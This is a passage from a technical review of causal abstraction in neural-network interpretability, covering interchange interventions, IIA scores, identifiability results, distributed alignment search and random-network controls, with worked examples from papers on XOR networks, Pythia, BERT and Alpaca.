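Changing p alone requires a kind of intervention that the older theory lacked. A hard intervention on h₁ replaces its rule with a number, which removes the part of h₁ that depends on Q. A soft intervention could replace the rule with h₁ := 0 + [x₃ = x₄], but writing this rule requires already knowing how the network computes Q, and nobody knows that for a trained network.

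Geiger and colleagues therefore define a more general operation, the interventional, which takes the old mechanisms and returns new ones built from them. Write F₁ and F₂ for the old rules of the two neurons. Setting p to a value a is then

h₁ := a + (F₁ − F₂)/2

h₂ := a − (F₁ − F₂)/2

and setting q to a value b is

h₁ := (F₁ + F₂)/2 + b

h₂ := (F₁ + F₂)/2 − b

The expression (F₁ − F₂)/2 computes q using the network's own method, so the researcher doesn't need to know that method.

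Interventionals are far too general to be useful on their own, because they include every possible change to a model's rules. Geiger and colleagues pick out the classes that behave like settings of separate variables, which they call intervention algebras. These share two properties with hard interventions:

- **Commutativity**: interventions on different variables have the same result in either order.
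- **Left-annihilativity**: when two interventions target the same variable, the second cancels the first.

Settings of p and q pass both tests. Setting p to a and then q to b gives h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and so does the reverse order. Setting p to 0 and then to 1 has the same effect as setting it to 1.

Suppose instead that the two proposed variables were p and h₁. On AABB, setting p to 0 and then h₁ to 2 leaves the neurons at (2, −1), while the reverse order leaves them at (1, −1). The order matters because p and h₁ overlap. Other operations fail the second test. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 twice restores its old value, and adding 2 to a neuron and then adding 3 raises it by 5, not by 3.

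### Modular features without linearity

This gives Geiger and colleagues their definition of a separable unit. Modular features are any set of variables that form an intervention algebra and that an invertible translation of the network's own variables gives access to. "Invertible" means that the translation loses nothing, as one can go from (h₁, h₂) to (p, q) and back. In the new variables, the letter network's rules are

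p := [x₁ = x₂], q := [x₃ = x₄], y := [p = q]

which is the algorithm, line for line.

The definition doesn't require the translation to be linear. Suppose a network stored both P and Q in one neuron, as h = 2P + Q. The neuron would hold 3 for AABB, 2 for AABC, 1 for ABCC and 0 for ABCD. No direction in activation space could separate P from Q, because there is only one dimension. But P and Q are the two binary digits of h, so an intervention can change one and keep the other. Setting P to 0 on AABB changes h from 3 to 1. Geiger and colleagues give a decimal version of this example, in which each intervention fixes one digit of a number, and show that such interventions form an intervention algebra.

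Geiger and colleagues chose this generality because they worry that the linear representation hypothesis is too restrictive. Many researchers accept this hypothesis, under which directions and flat subspaces are enough to analyse a network. If it is true, rotations are the only translations needed. But Geiger and colleagues point to simple recurrent networks whose "onion" representations have no linear description.

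The drawback is that modular features are very easy to find. Geiger and colleagues prove that every invertible translation gives an exact description of the network, so even an arbitrary scrambling of the neurons produces variables that pass both tests. Those variables may still fail to match a particular algorithm, but finding a match becomes trivial if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated.

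The definition also counts some mechanisms as separable that aren't separate parts in the everyday sense. In the earlier example of the neurons m and n, replacing the rule for m alone damaged both values computed from them. The two computations are still separable under Geiger and colleagues' definition, because an interventional can rewrite the rules for m and n together. The mechanisms are separate in the translated model, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the weights contain a separate piece for each one that someone could delete.

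### Interchange interventions and their score

Each swap between AABB and ABCD was an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues use that term only when the new values come from another input, and use "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden activations. When the quantity is spread over several neurons, a distributed interchange intervention translates the activations into new variables, swaps one of them, and translates back.

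For a linear subspace, this takes one line. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write it as

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o is the activation on the base, h_c is the activation on the source, and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The formula removes the base's component in that subspace and inserts the source's. In the letter network, R is the single vector (1, 1)/√2. With h_o = (2, 0) and h_c = (0, 0), the formula gives (1, −1), the same as before. Here the right direction follows from the rules of the network, whereas in a trained network a method such as distributed alignment search has to learn it from data.

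Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For N swaps,

IIA = (1/N) Σ_i 1[out(L_i) = out(H_ω(i))]

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is just the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm. Four pairs of different inputs show how the score works:

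| Base | Source | Algorithm, P from source | Network, h₁ from source | Network, p from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | ABCD | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AABB | AABC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ABCC | AABB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AABC | AABB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping p gives the same output as the algorithm on all four pairs, so its IIA is 100 per cent. Swapping h₁ does so on two of the four, so its IIA is 50 per cent.

The output rule doesn't use h₁, so swapping h₁ never changes the output. The unchanged output still agrees with the algorithm whenever the base and the source have the same value of P, which is true of half the possible combinations. A score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that h₁ is half right. If the letters are drawn at random from the alphabet, two letters match only once in 26 times, so P is almost always 0 on both inputs and h₁ scores about 93 per cent. An IIA is hard to interpret without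 knowing which swaps were tested and what a component with no effect would have scored on them.

The swaps also depend on a consistent matching between activations and values. A researcher can find which activations stand for P = 1 by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and pairing each activation with the value of P. This fails if two inputs produce the same activation but differ in P. For example, the neuron h₂ is 0 on both AABB and ABCD, so P can't be determined from h₂ alone. Geiger and colleagues note that in such a case the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that matching.

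### Degrees of faithfulness

Trained networks rarely meet the all-or-nothing standard of exact abstraction. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) introduced a graded version that takes the largest gap between the two models over all the interventions considered. Geiger and colleagues generalise this into a family of scores, each defined by how it measures the similarity of two states, how likely it makes each intervention, and how it summarises the results in a single number. IIA counts two states as similar only if their outputs are equal, and averages the results. Other scores compare probabilities or logits.

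These choices can reverse the conclusion. With random letters, the idle neuron h₁ does well on average but fails completely in the worst case. Geiger and colleagues think the right measure depends on the use, and that safety may require an account to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input but not on others. This is sensible, but two papers can then both report 90 per cent faithfulness and have shown quite different things.

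### Other methods in the same scheme

Geiger and colleagues argue that most of the field's methods test some causal abstraction, although often a very small one. Patching fits this description most directly. If swapping an activation changes the output exactly as much as changing the whole input would, then everything in the input that affects the output passes through that activation, and the network reduces to a three-variable chain from input to activation to output.

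For an ablation, the simple model has an input, an output and a switch that records whether the component is working, and no variable for the concept the component is supposed to carry. Fixing p at 0 in the letter network makes the output wrong whenever the first two letters match, so the network uses p. But the ablation alone doesn't show that the output depends on whether p equals q.

The same three-variable model covers circuit analysis and causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing uses its proposed algorithm only to choose which inputs can replace each other. Unlike causal scrubbing, an interchange intervention sets P to a new value in the algorithm and compares the consequences, so it can reveal when a proposed algorithm gets the direction of a change wrong.

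In this scheme, a sparse autoencoder is an attempt at an invertible translation, with the encoder as τ and the decoder as its inverse. The translation is only approximate, because in practice there is always some reconstruction error. Even with perfect reconstruction, many combinations of feature strengths would correspond to no activation, because the dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions. Setting one feature by itself can produce such a combination, as with the three overlapping directions in a plane from the discussion of superposition.

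Steering, which usually adds a fixed vector to an activation, can control a network's output without explaining how the network computes it. Suppose that the letter network had a third neuron h₃ that is 0 on every input, and that the output rule were y := [h₂ + h₃ = 0]. Setting h₃ to 1 would change the answer on AABB from 1 to 0, so h₃ could be used to control the network. But h₃ plays no part in how the network answers real inputs, and an interchange intervention on it would never change the answer, because every source input supplies the same 0. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a successful interchange analysis implies an ability to control the network, but that the reverse does not hold.

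### What a perfect score leaves open

A perfect IIA is much better evidence than matching outputs. It means the network contains a quantity that researchers can set independently, and that the output changed as the algorithm predicted in every swap they tried. But like steering, it directly tests only the quantity's effects. In the letter network, swapping p would give an IIA of 100 per cent no matter how the network compared the first two letters.

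More than one algorithm can also have a perfect score. Another algorithm computes a single variable D := P − Q and outputs 1 if D = 0. If D is matched with h₂, every swap gives the predicted output. The two algorithms are compatible, because merging P and Q into one variable turns the first into the second. But someone who knew only the first might expect separate signals for P and Q to reach the output, when only their difference does.

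The same thing happens in a large language model. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and looked for a subspace that carried the answer. They found one after the feed-forward block of layer 18 with an IIA of 100 per cent, meaning that swapping its contents between two questions always produced the predicted month. This seems to show that the model has computed "February" by this layer.

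They then copied the corresponding activations from questions about months into plain addition prompts of the form "a + b =". Copying from the August question made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, since August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14. If the model had already worked out the month, the copied activations should have carried information about February instead. Over 60 per cent of these swaps gave the predicted sum (counting answers exactly 100 too high), and none made the model name a month. Sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both mean September.

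So at layer 18 the model holds an ordinary sum, which later layers convert into a month. "Output month" was a correct but coarse description that merged 9 with 21. No swap between two questions about months could have revealed this, because both sums lead to the same answer. The difference matters for repairing the model. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the correct sum still appeared in 63 per cent of the swaps, so many of its mistakes seem to come from the conversion, a step missing from the algorithm with the perfect score.

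## When the evidence can single out one mechanism

Swapping activations between questions about months could not reveal the step missing from the proposed algorithm. Statisticians would say that those swaps did not identify the algorithm. Something is identifiable if the evidence and some stated assumptions together leave only one possibility. Harmless differences, such as the order of the variables or the scale used to measure them, don't count as separate possibilities.

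For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't tell whether they are 6 and 4 or 9 and 1. Hearing the total again won't help, but a different kind of evidence, that the numbers differ by 2, shows that they are 6 and 4.

Researchers can ask whether a network's activations determine a single set of features (a question about representations) or whether experiments on the network determine a single algorithm (a question about mechanisms). They have studied the first question for longer and know several conditions under which the answer is yes.

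### Two descriptions of the same data

Causal representation learning usually assumes that hidden factors s produce the data x through an unknown function g, so that x = g(s). The goal is to recover s from x alone.

Suppose that texts have two hidden factors, sentiment s₁ and formality s₂. They vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

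a = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, b = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

A cloud of points drawn from two such bell curves is perfectly round, so it looks the same after the turn. This means a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curves. Since s₁ = (a − b)/√2 and s₂ = (a + b)/√2, we can rewrite g as a function of a and b that produces exactly the same texts. We couldn't tell which description is right from any amount of text. But a learner who settled on a and b would have two independent features that each change both sentiment and formality. For example, raising a by 1 raises both by about 0.71.

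If g is linear, distributions other than bell curves can help identify the factors. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating them tilts the square, which changes the distribution. If g can be nonlinear, the problem affects these distributions too, because one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching. This gives a new pair of factors with the original distribution but a different meaning. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) credits Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) with the general result that independent factors can't be recovered from nonlinear mixtures without further assumptions.

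A helpful assumption must give the true factors a property that the rotated ones lack. Interventions can do this. Changing only sentiment changes one true factor but both rotated factors, a and b, so anyone who knows that the researcher changed only one factor can reject the rotated description. Pairs of texts that share some factors work similarly, provided the learner prefers descriptions in which few things change. Another option is to limit how the factors can act on the data.

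### Factors that act on different outputs

Matthes and colleagues limit how the factors affect the output. They define independence by what each factor does, regardless of how often particular values occur together, so the factors can be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature were at the weather stations.

Their strictest criterion, Type D (for "disjoint"), says that each output responds to at most one factor. For factors of one dimension each, this means that

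(∂x_k/∂s_i)(∂x_k/∂s_j) = 0

for every output x_k and every two different factors. An image with one ball on the left and another on the right would qualify if each factor moved one ball and each pixel belonged to only one ball's area. For a smaller example, let x = (s₁, 2s₁, s₂). The first two outputs depend only on s₁ and the last only on s₂. After the 45-degree turn, a and b each affect all three outputs, so the rotated description breaks the rule.

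Matthes and colleagues prove that Type D is enough for uniqueness under some conditions. No true factor can split into parts that act on separate outputs. The learned model must have the same number of factors as the true one, obey the same rule and be able to produce all the data. Both models must also be smooth and locally invertible. Each learned factor then locally matches one true factor, up to order and an invertible change of scale.

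The match between learned and true factors could differ between regions, with a learned factor tracking the left ball in some images and the right ball in others. Matthes and colleagues rule this out if the space of true factors has no holes and stays in one piece when any one factor is fixed. The learned model must also cover the data without folds or gaps. Many ordinary spaces, such as the inside of a cube, meet both conditions on the true factors.

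Type D is too strict for most images, since objects cast shadows and hide one another. Type M allows overlap, as long as each factor affects at least one output that the other doesn't. With x = (s₁, s₁ + s₂, s₂), both factors affect the middle output, but only s₁ affects the first and only s₂ affects the third. The rotated factors fail this test because a affects all three outputs, including the two that b affects. Type M needs two extra conditions for uniqueness. First, the learned model can't have more links from factors to outputs than the true one (the rotated version has five, against four). Second, the effects of true factors can't cancel out inside a learned factor, as the effects of s₁ and s₂ on the middle output do in b.

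These results are impressive because they don't assume that the factors are statistically independent, but they probably won't apply directly to language model activations. A feature there is usually a direction with some component along nearly every neuron, and both criteria fail if every feature affects every neuron. "Mechanistic" also has a narrower meaning in this work. It describes how a hidden factor shapes the data, not the steps by which a network computes something.

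### Learning from pairs of texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only three differ between the two. Nobody has to label which concepts differ or know how many do.

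The method takes the model's final-layer activation for each text, at the last token, and subtracts one from the other to get a difference δ. A small autoencoder then encodes δ as a list of concept changes and rebuilds it:

r = W_e(δ − b_d) + b_e

δ̂ = W_d r + b_d

Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in r at or below a limit β. This autoencoder only has to encode what changed, rather than everything in an activation as an ordinary sparse autoencoder does.

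The guarantee has four conditions:

- The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- The changes seen across all the pairs span every varying concept.
- For each concept, the pairs that leave it alone must between them change every other concept, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

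If all four hold and β equals the true average number of changes, the best solution recovers the varying concepts up to order and scale. Each column of W_d is then a steering vector for one concept.

The rotation example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose half the pairs change only sentiment and the other half only formality. The true description averages one change per pair and the rotated description averages two, so setting β to 1 excludes the rotation. If every pair changed both concepts, the average would be two in either description, and limiting β wouldn't distinguish them. Without the limit on β, the first three conditions determine the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture, which allows every rotation.

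The condition allows each pair to change more than one concept. With three concepts, it is enough to have some pairs that change the first and second, some that change the second and third, and some that change the first and third. But if the first and second always change together, the method can't separate them.

The weakest part of the guarantee is β, because nobody knows the true average for real text. Joshi and colleagues also replace the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their sizes, which is easier to train, so their practical method differs slightly from the one in the proof. They report that it outperforms ordinary sparse autoencoders in many settings. Even a perfect result would isolate only representations, because the vectors describe how the final layer stores concepts, not how earlier layers computed them.

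### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Algorithms are harder to identify than factors. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the team to list the possible explanations and check them. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

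A network can build XOR from simpler steps in many ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Alternatively, it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. These algorithms have different intermediate variables, so experiments might show which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's usual strategies. They started with circuits, testing every possible subset of the network's parts as a standalone network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such labellings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

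Next, the researchers started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for their variables, scoring each match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total even after the researchers removed those that merely restricted a broader match. The interchange interventions therefore determined neither the algorithm nor its location in the network.

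Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Looking for the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

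The totals overstate how much some of these explanations conflict. If a network stores the same value in two places, a search will count two locations for one variable, and an engineer might be happy with either. But redundancy doesn't explain why two different algorithms both scored perfectly.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so there are few chances to rule out an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. This may be because computing more functions leaves a network less room for alternatives.

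That is some reason to hope for better results from language models, although they also have far more parts. Méloux and colleagues separated the last few layers, which had three neurons each, from a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

The matches for XOR used ordinary groups of neurons, but causal abstraction also allows any invertible translation of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this translation an alignment map, and they prove that with no limit on its complexity, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task. Their proof has five assumptions:

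- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
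- The network gives the right answer on every input.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the condition about different activations. The condition about reachable answers can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it seldom does.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It in effect gives each activation that arises in a layer its own serial number, which is possible because there are more real numbers than activations to label. The map translates the activation into new coordinates, each of which contains the whole serial number. Any single coordinate is therefore enough to identify the network's input and work out the value of any variable in the algorithm.

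In the four-letter task, swapping the coordinate for P from ABCD into the run on AABB gives that coordinate the serial number of ABCD, while the others keep that of AABB. No ordinary input produces this combination, so whoever builds the map can choose which activation it translates back into. The algorithm now has P = 0 and Q = 1, which gives an output of 0, so the builder picks an unused activation from which the network's later layers also output 0. Under the third assumption, such an activation exists, and there are infinitely many because a tiny change to it leaves the output the same. Each combination can therefore have its own activation, which keeps the map invertible.

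Every swap then gives the predicted output. The map does all the computation involving P and Q. The construction never uses the network's own method of reaching the answer, so it works equally well for an algorithm unrelated to that method.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: maps that select individual neurons, linear maps as used in distributed alignment search, and nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks.

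The first experiment used a network of three 16-neuron layers that judges whether two pairs of items are alike in the same way, as in the letter task. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both comparisons fitted the early layers well and the last layer much worse, which might suggest that the network makes the comparisons early on. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. It even scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

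The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on indirect object identification, using an algorithm whose one variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained models of every size.

Those models can't do the task, so they violate the last assumption of the theorem. They can score perfectly because an untrained transformer still passes on information about its input, and the map has learned which activations make the later layers give which answer. If the base and the source were the same input, the swap would change nothing and the model would make its usual mistakes. The high scores come from swaps between different inputs, where the map can affect the result.

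Requiring the network to also match the algorithm without any swaps would rule out the untrained models. But researchers usually care about trained models that get the answers right, and for those the requirement wouldn't rule out a wrong algorithm.

### Whether limits on the map solve the problem

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Results for the largest Pythia model offer some support for this. A complicated map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score rose roughly as the model improved, as a measure of the model's own computation should.

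Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Allowing only linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to discover. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may supply part of the answer. A similar dispute arose over probes, which are small models trained to read a property from activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself, and according to Sutter and colleagues, the field never settled how powerful a probe should be.

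In practice, restricting the maps to linear ones is still a sensible starting point. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear map, although some features need more than one dimension. Finding a good linear match is evidence about the network, because the match could have failed.

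Testing a map on new inputs can also reveal that it is bad. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored low. The map had apparently memorised facts about particular names, and had passed the usual test on unseen sentences only because the names in them were familiar.

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their answer on this kind of failure. They accept the theorem and keep the broad definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untested inputs or after further training.

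Their example is a child who can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same skill should work for a pair of arrows. If it doesn't, the proposed algorithm was wrong or applied only to faces and shapes. They cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle unusual versions of a task, such as a question about price ranges that gives the price in Turkish lira.

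They overstate how hard it was for Sutter and colleagues to learn the strange maps, which they say couldn't be learned even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true only of the algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, which scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Training found nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms, including the one for names, so the difficulty of learning a map is poor protection against a false match.

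Requiring the map to generalise is a much stronger condition, and it rules out maps that memorise. But limits on the map only make a match informative. They don't make it unique. Neither this requirement nor a ban on complicated maps would narrow down the XOR network's 159 matches. Those matches used plain groups of neurons, so the ban would allow them, and XOR has only four inputs, so there are no new ones on which a wrong algorithm could fail.

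### Random networks as a control

Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. In 2009, a group put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using the standard analysis of the time. Some results came out positive by chance because the group had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for the number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, an older Google language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were statistically significant by the usual test. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the randomized model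 had learned nothing.

A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. The probe is harder to deal with. Random weights scramble the words of a review without destroying them, so the activations do contain information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had computed sentiment. The paper cites other work in which sparse autoencoders found features that looked interpretable in randomly initialised transformers.

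Its basic remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks with the same design and see whether the trained one does better. If training made no difference, the chance of the trained network beating all of 20 random ones would be 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. Other controls randomise only one block of the network, rotate the activations at random, or shuffle the labels. These controls test different things. Randomising one block, for example, tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned. When the researchers applied such a test to probes, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

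This control is easy to run, and it would have immediately exposed the problem with the nonlinear maps for names, since the untrained Pythia models scored as well as the trained ones. But it can't show which of several explanations of the same trained network is right, and the paper calls it a low bar.

For that problem, the paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Its error is

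L(e) = E_q[D(q(N), S_e(q))]

where q is a question about the network N, such as what it outputs after a particular swap. The network's true answer is q(N), the answer according to explanation e is S_e(q), and D measures how far apart they are. The average runs over all the questions the researcher cares about. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then IIA is simply 1 − L(e). An explanation is identifiable if no other has an equally low error.

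The problem has two sources. A researcher may allow too many kinds of explanation, as with unlimited maps, and can fix this by allowing fewer. Or the network may contain several routes that would each produce the behaviour, in which case the researcher needs tests that better distinguish between them, usually more targeted interventions. For example, swaps distinguish between explanations better than ablations do. If several explanations still fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the XOR network, this would mean reporting 159 matches, which is honest but of little use to someone who wants to edit the network.

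### Matching claims to evidence

Researchers can also avoid trouble by making weaker claims. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get the model to comply.

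| Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can predict refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
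| Counterfactual: on a prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have worked on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

By this standard, much of the field's language claims more than its evidence supports. A sparse autoencoder gives only associational evidence, and so does a written description that predicts when a feature will be active. Finding a circuit by ablation gives interventional evidence that removing those parts changes the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other circuits that would explain the behaviour equally well.

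The scheme is useful for catching overstatement, but stronger evidence doesn't necessarily single out one mechanism. All 159 matches in the XOR network passed an interventional test. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat identifiability as a separate requirement, meaning that a researcher who has chosen a question must still show that the evidence rules out the other answers.

They are perhaps too pessimistic about counterfactuals, which they consider largely impossible to verify without controlled data. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing one activation the second time, and see what would have happened, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day. It is much harder to show that the change affected only the model's decision to refuse.

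## Experiments that search for a proposed variable

Méloux and colleagues could list thousands of explanations for a tiny XOR network, but nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers usually propose one algorithm and search the model's activations for its variables. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Earlier searches tried one group of neurons after another. DAS instead learns a rotation of the activation space by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. It adjusts the rotation in small steps to reduce a measured error.

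### How the search works

A search has five steps:

1. Propose an algorithm for the task and choose one of its variables, V.
2. Collect pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. For each pair, work out what the algorithm would answer on b if V had the value it has on s. This answer, y, is the label.
3. Choose a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions k, and start with an arbitrary k-dimensional subspace of the activations there.
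4. Swap the contents of the subspace from s into the run on b, see how probable the network makes y, and rotate the subspace slightly to make y more probable. Repeat this over many pairs, leaving the network's own weights alone.
5. Score the final subspace on new pairs by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The swap is the distributed interchange intervention described earlier, with the columns of R spanning the subspace. It turns the base activation into a new activation h, and training minimises the error

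L(R) = −Σ log p(y | b, h)

where p is the probability that the network gives y on b after the swap. The sum runs over all the training pairs.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "x₁ AND x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Let V be the first input, the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). The algorithm predicts "true". Swapping h₁ alone leaves the neurons at 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". Swapping along a direction 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis gives 0.60 and 1.28, or 1.88 in total, and the answer is "true". Gradient descent can find this direction by turning a little at a time. It has some leeway, since any angle from 14 to 23 degrees gives the predicted answer on all sixteen pairs of inputs.

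The first real test of DAS used a small network trained to detect whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, as in the letter task. DAS aligned the network perfectly with an algorithm that checks each pair for a match, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent. These scores came from the pairs used in training, whereas later studies generally use new pairs.

Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the subspace for "the first pair matches" to see whether it also held the identity of the first object. The search scored about 50 per cent, no better than chance, so the network seemed to store the comparison without the objects. In a second experiment, they trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "someone in a car" follows from "someone in a taxi". DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether the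 first word implies the second, but a search inside that subspace recovered the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The subspace held the two words rather than their relation. Swapping it still worked because later layers can work out the relation from the words.

### The Alpaca experiment

DAS still required someone to guess the number of dimensions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns where each variable's block of rotated coordinates begins and ends. During training, coordinate i takes part in the swap with strength

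m_i = σ((i − c₁)/β) σ((c₂ − i)/β)

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and c₁ and c₂ are the learned boundaries. Lowering β gradually sharpens the edges until every coordinate is either in or out.

They applied it to Alpaca, a 2023 model with seven billion weights that could follow simple instructions. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and otherwise no. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

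| Proposed variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The two limits as a single item | 72% | about 60% |

The first two clearly did best, and they are compatible because the first only leaves one comparison for later. Wu and colleagues also tested the subspaces under other conditions. A rotation learned with the limits $5.49 and $8.49 scored 95 per cent with the limits $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the score by only a few points.

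The checks were useful because Boundless DAS also found subspaces with scores of up to 69 per cent in a model of the same design with random weights. Those subspaces scored zero on every check. The best score on the trained model, 90 per cent, was higher than that model's own accuracy. Wu and colleagues thought that a swap could occasionally put the model in a better state, a possibility that later became important.

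### Automating more of the search

Someone using Boundless DAS still has to try layers and positions one by one. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the position. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations on both inputs, then picks the words to swap activations between. It also produces a vector v, and the reflection I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv) reorients a fixed subspace to suit the description.

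RAVEL is a benchmark for changing one fact about something without changing others. HyperDAS averaged 84.7 per cent on it, against 76.0 for an earlier version of DAS with hand-picked positions, but needed about 2.4 times as much computation. Much of the gain came from reading and writing in different places. For three-token city names, HyperDAS usually took information from the last token of one name and inserted it at the second-last token of the other. When Sun and colleagues made it treat the two inputs alike, the average fell to 76.9. If a variable is stored in one place, one would expect to read and set it there, so the lower figure is probably the better measure of what HyperDAS locates.

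A search network this powerful can also score well without finding the variable. It could detect which fact the prompt asks for, and make the swap at an effective position only when that is the fact it was supposed to change. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt from the network. They also added a penalty to stop it from blending many positions together.

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, mainly save time. They first record how each variable of the proposed algorithm changes the answer when swapped, averaged or listed over many pairs, which gives a vector u_i. They do the same for each candidate part of the network, which gives a vector v_j. They then choose matching weights Π_ij that make

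Σ_ij Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖²

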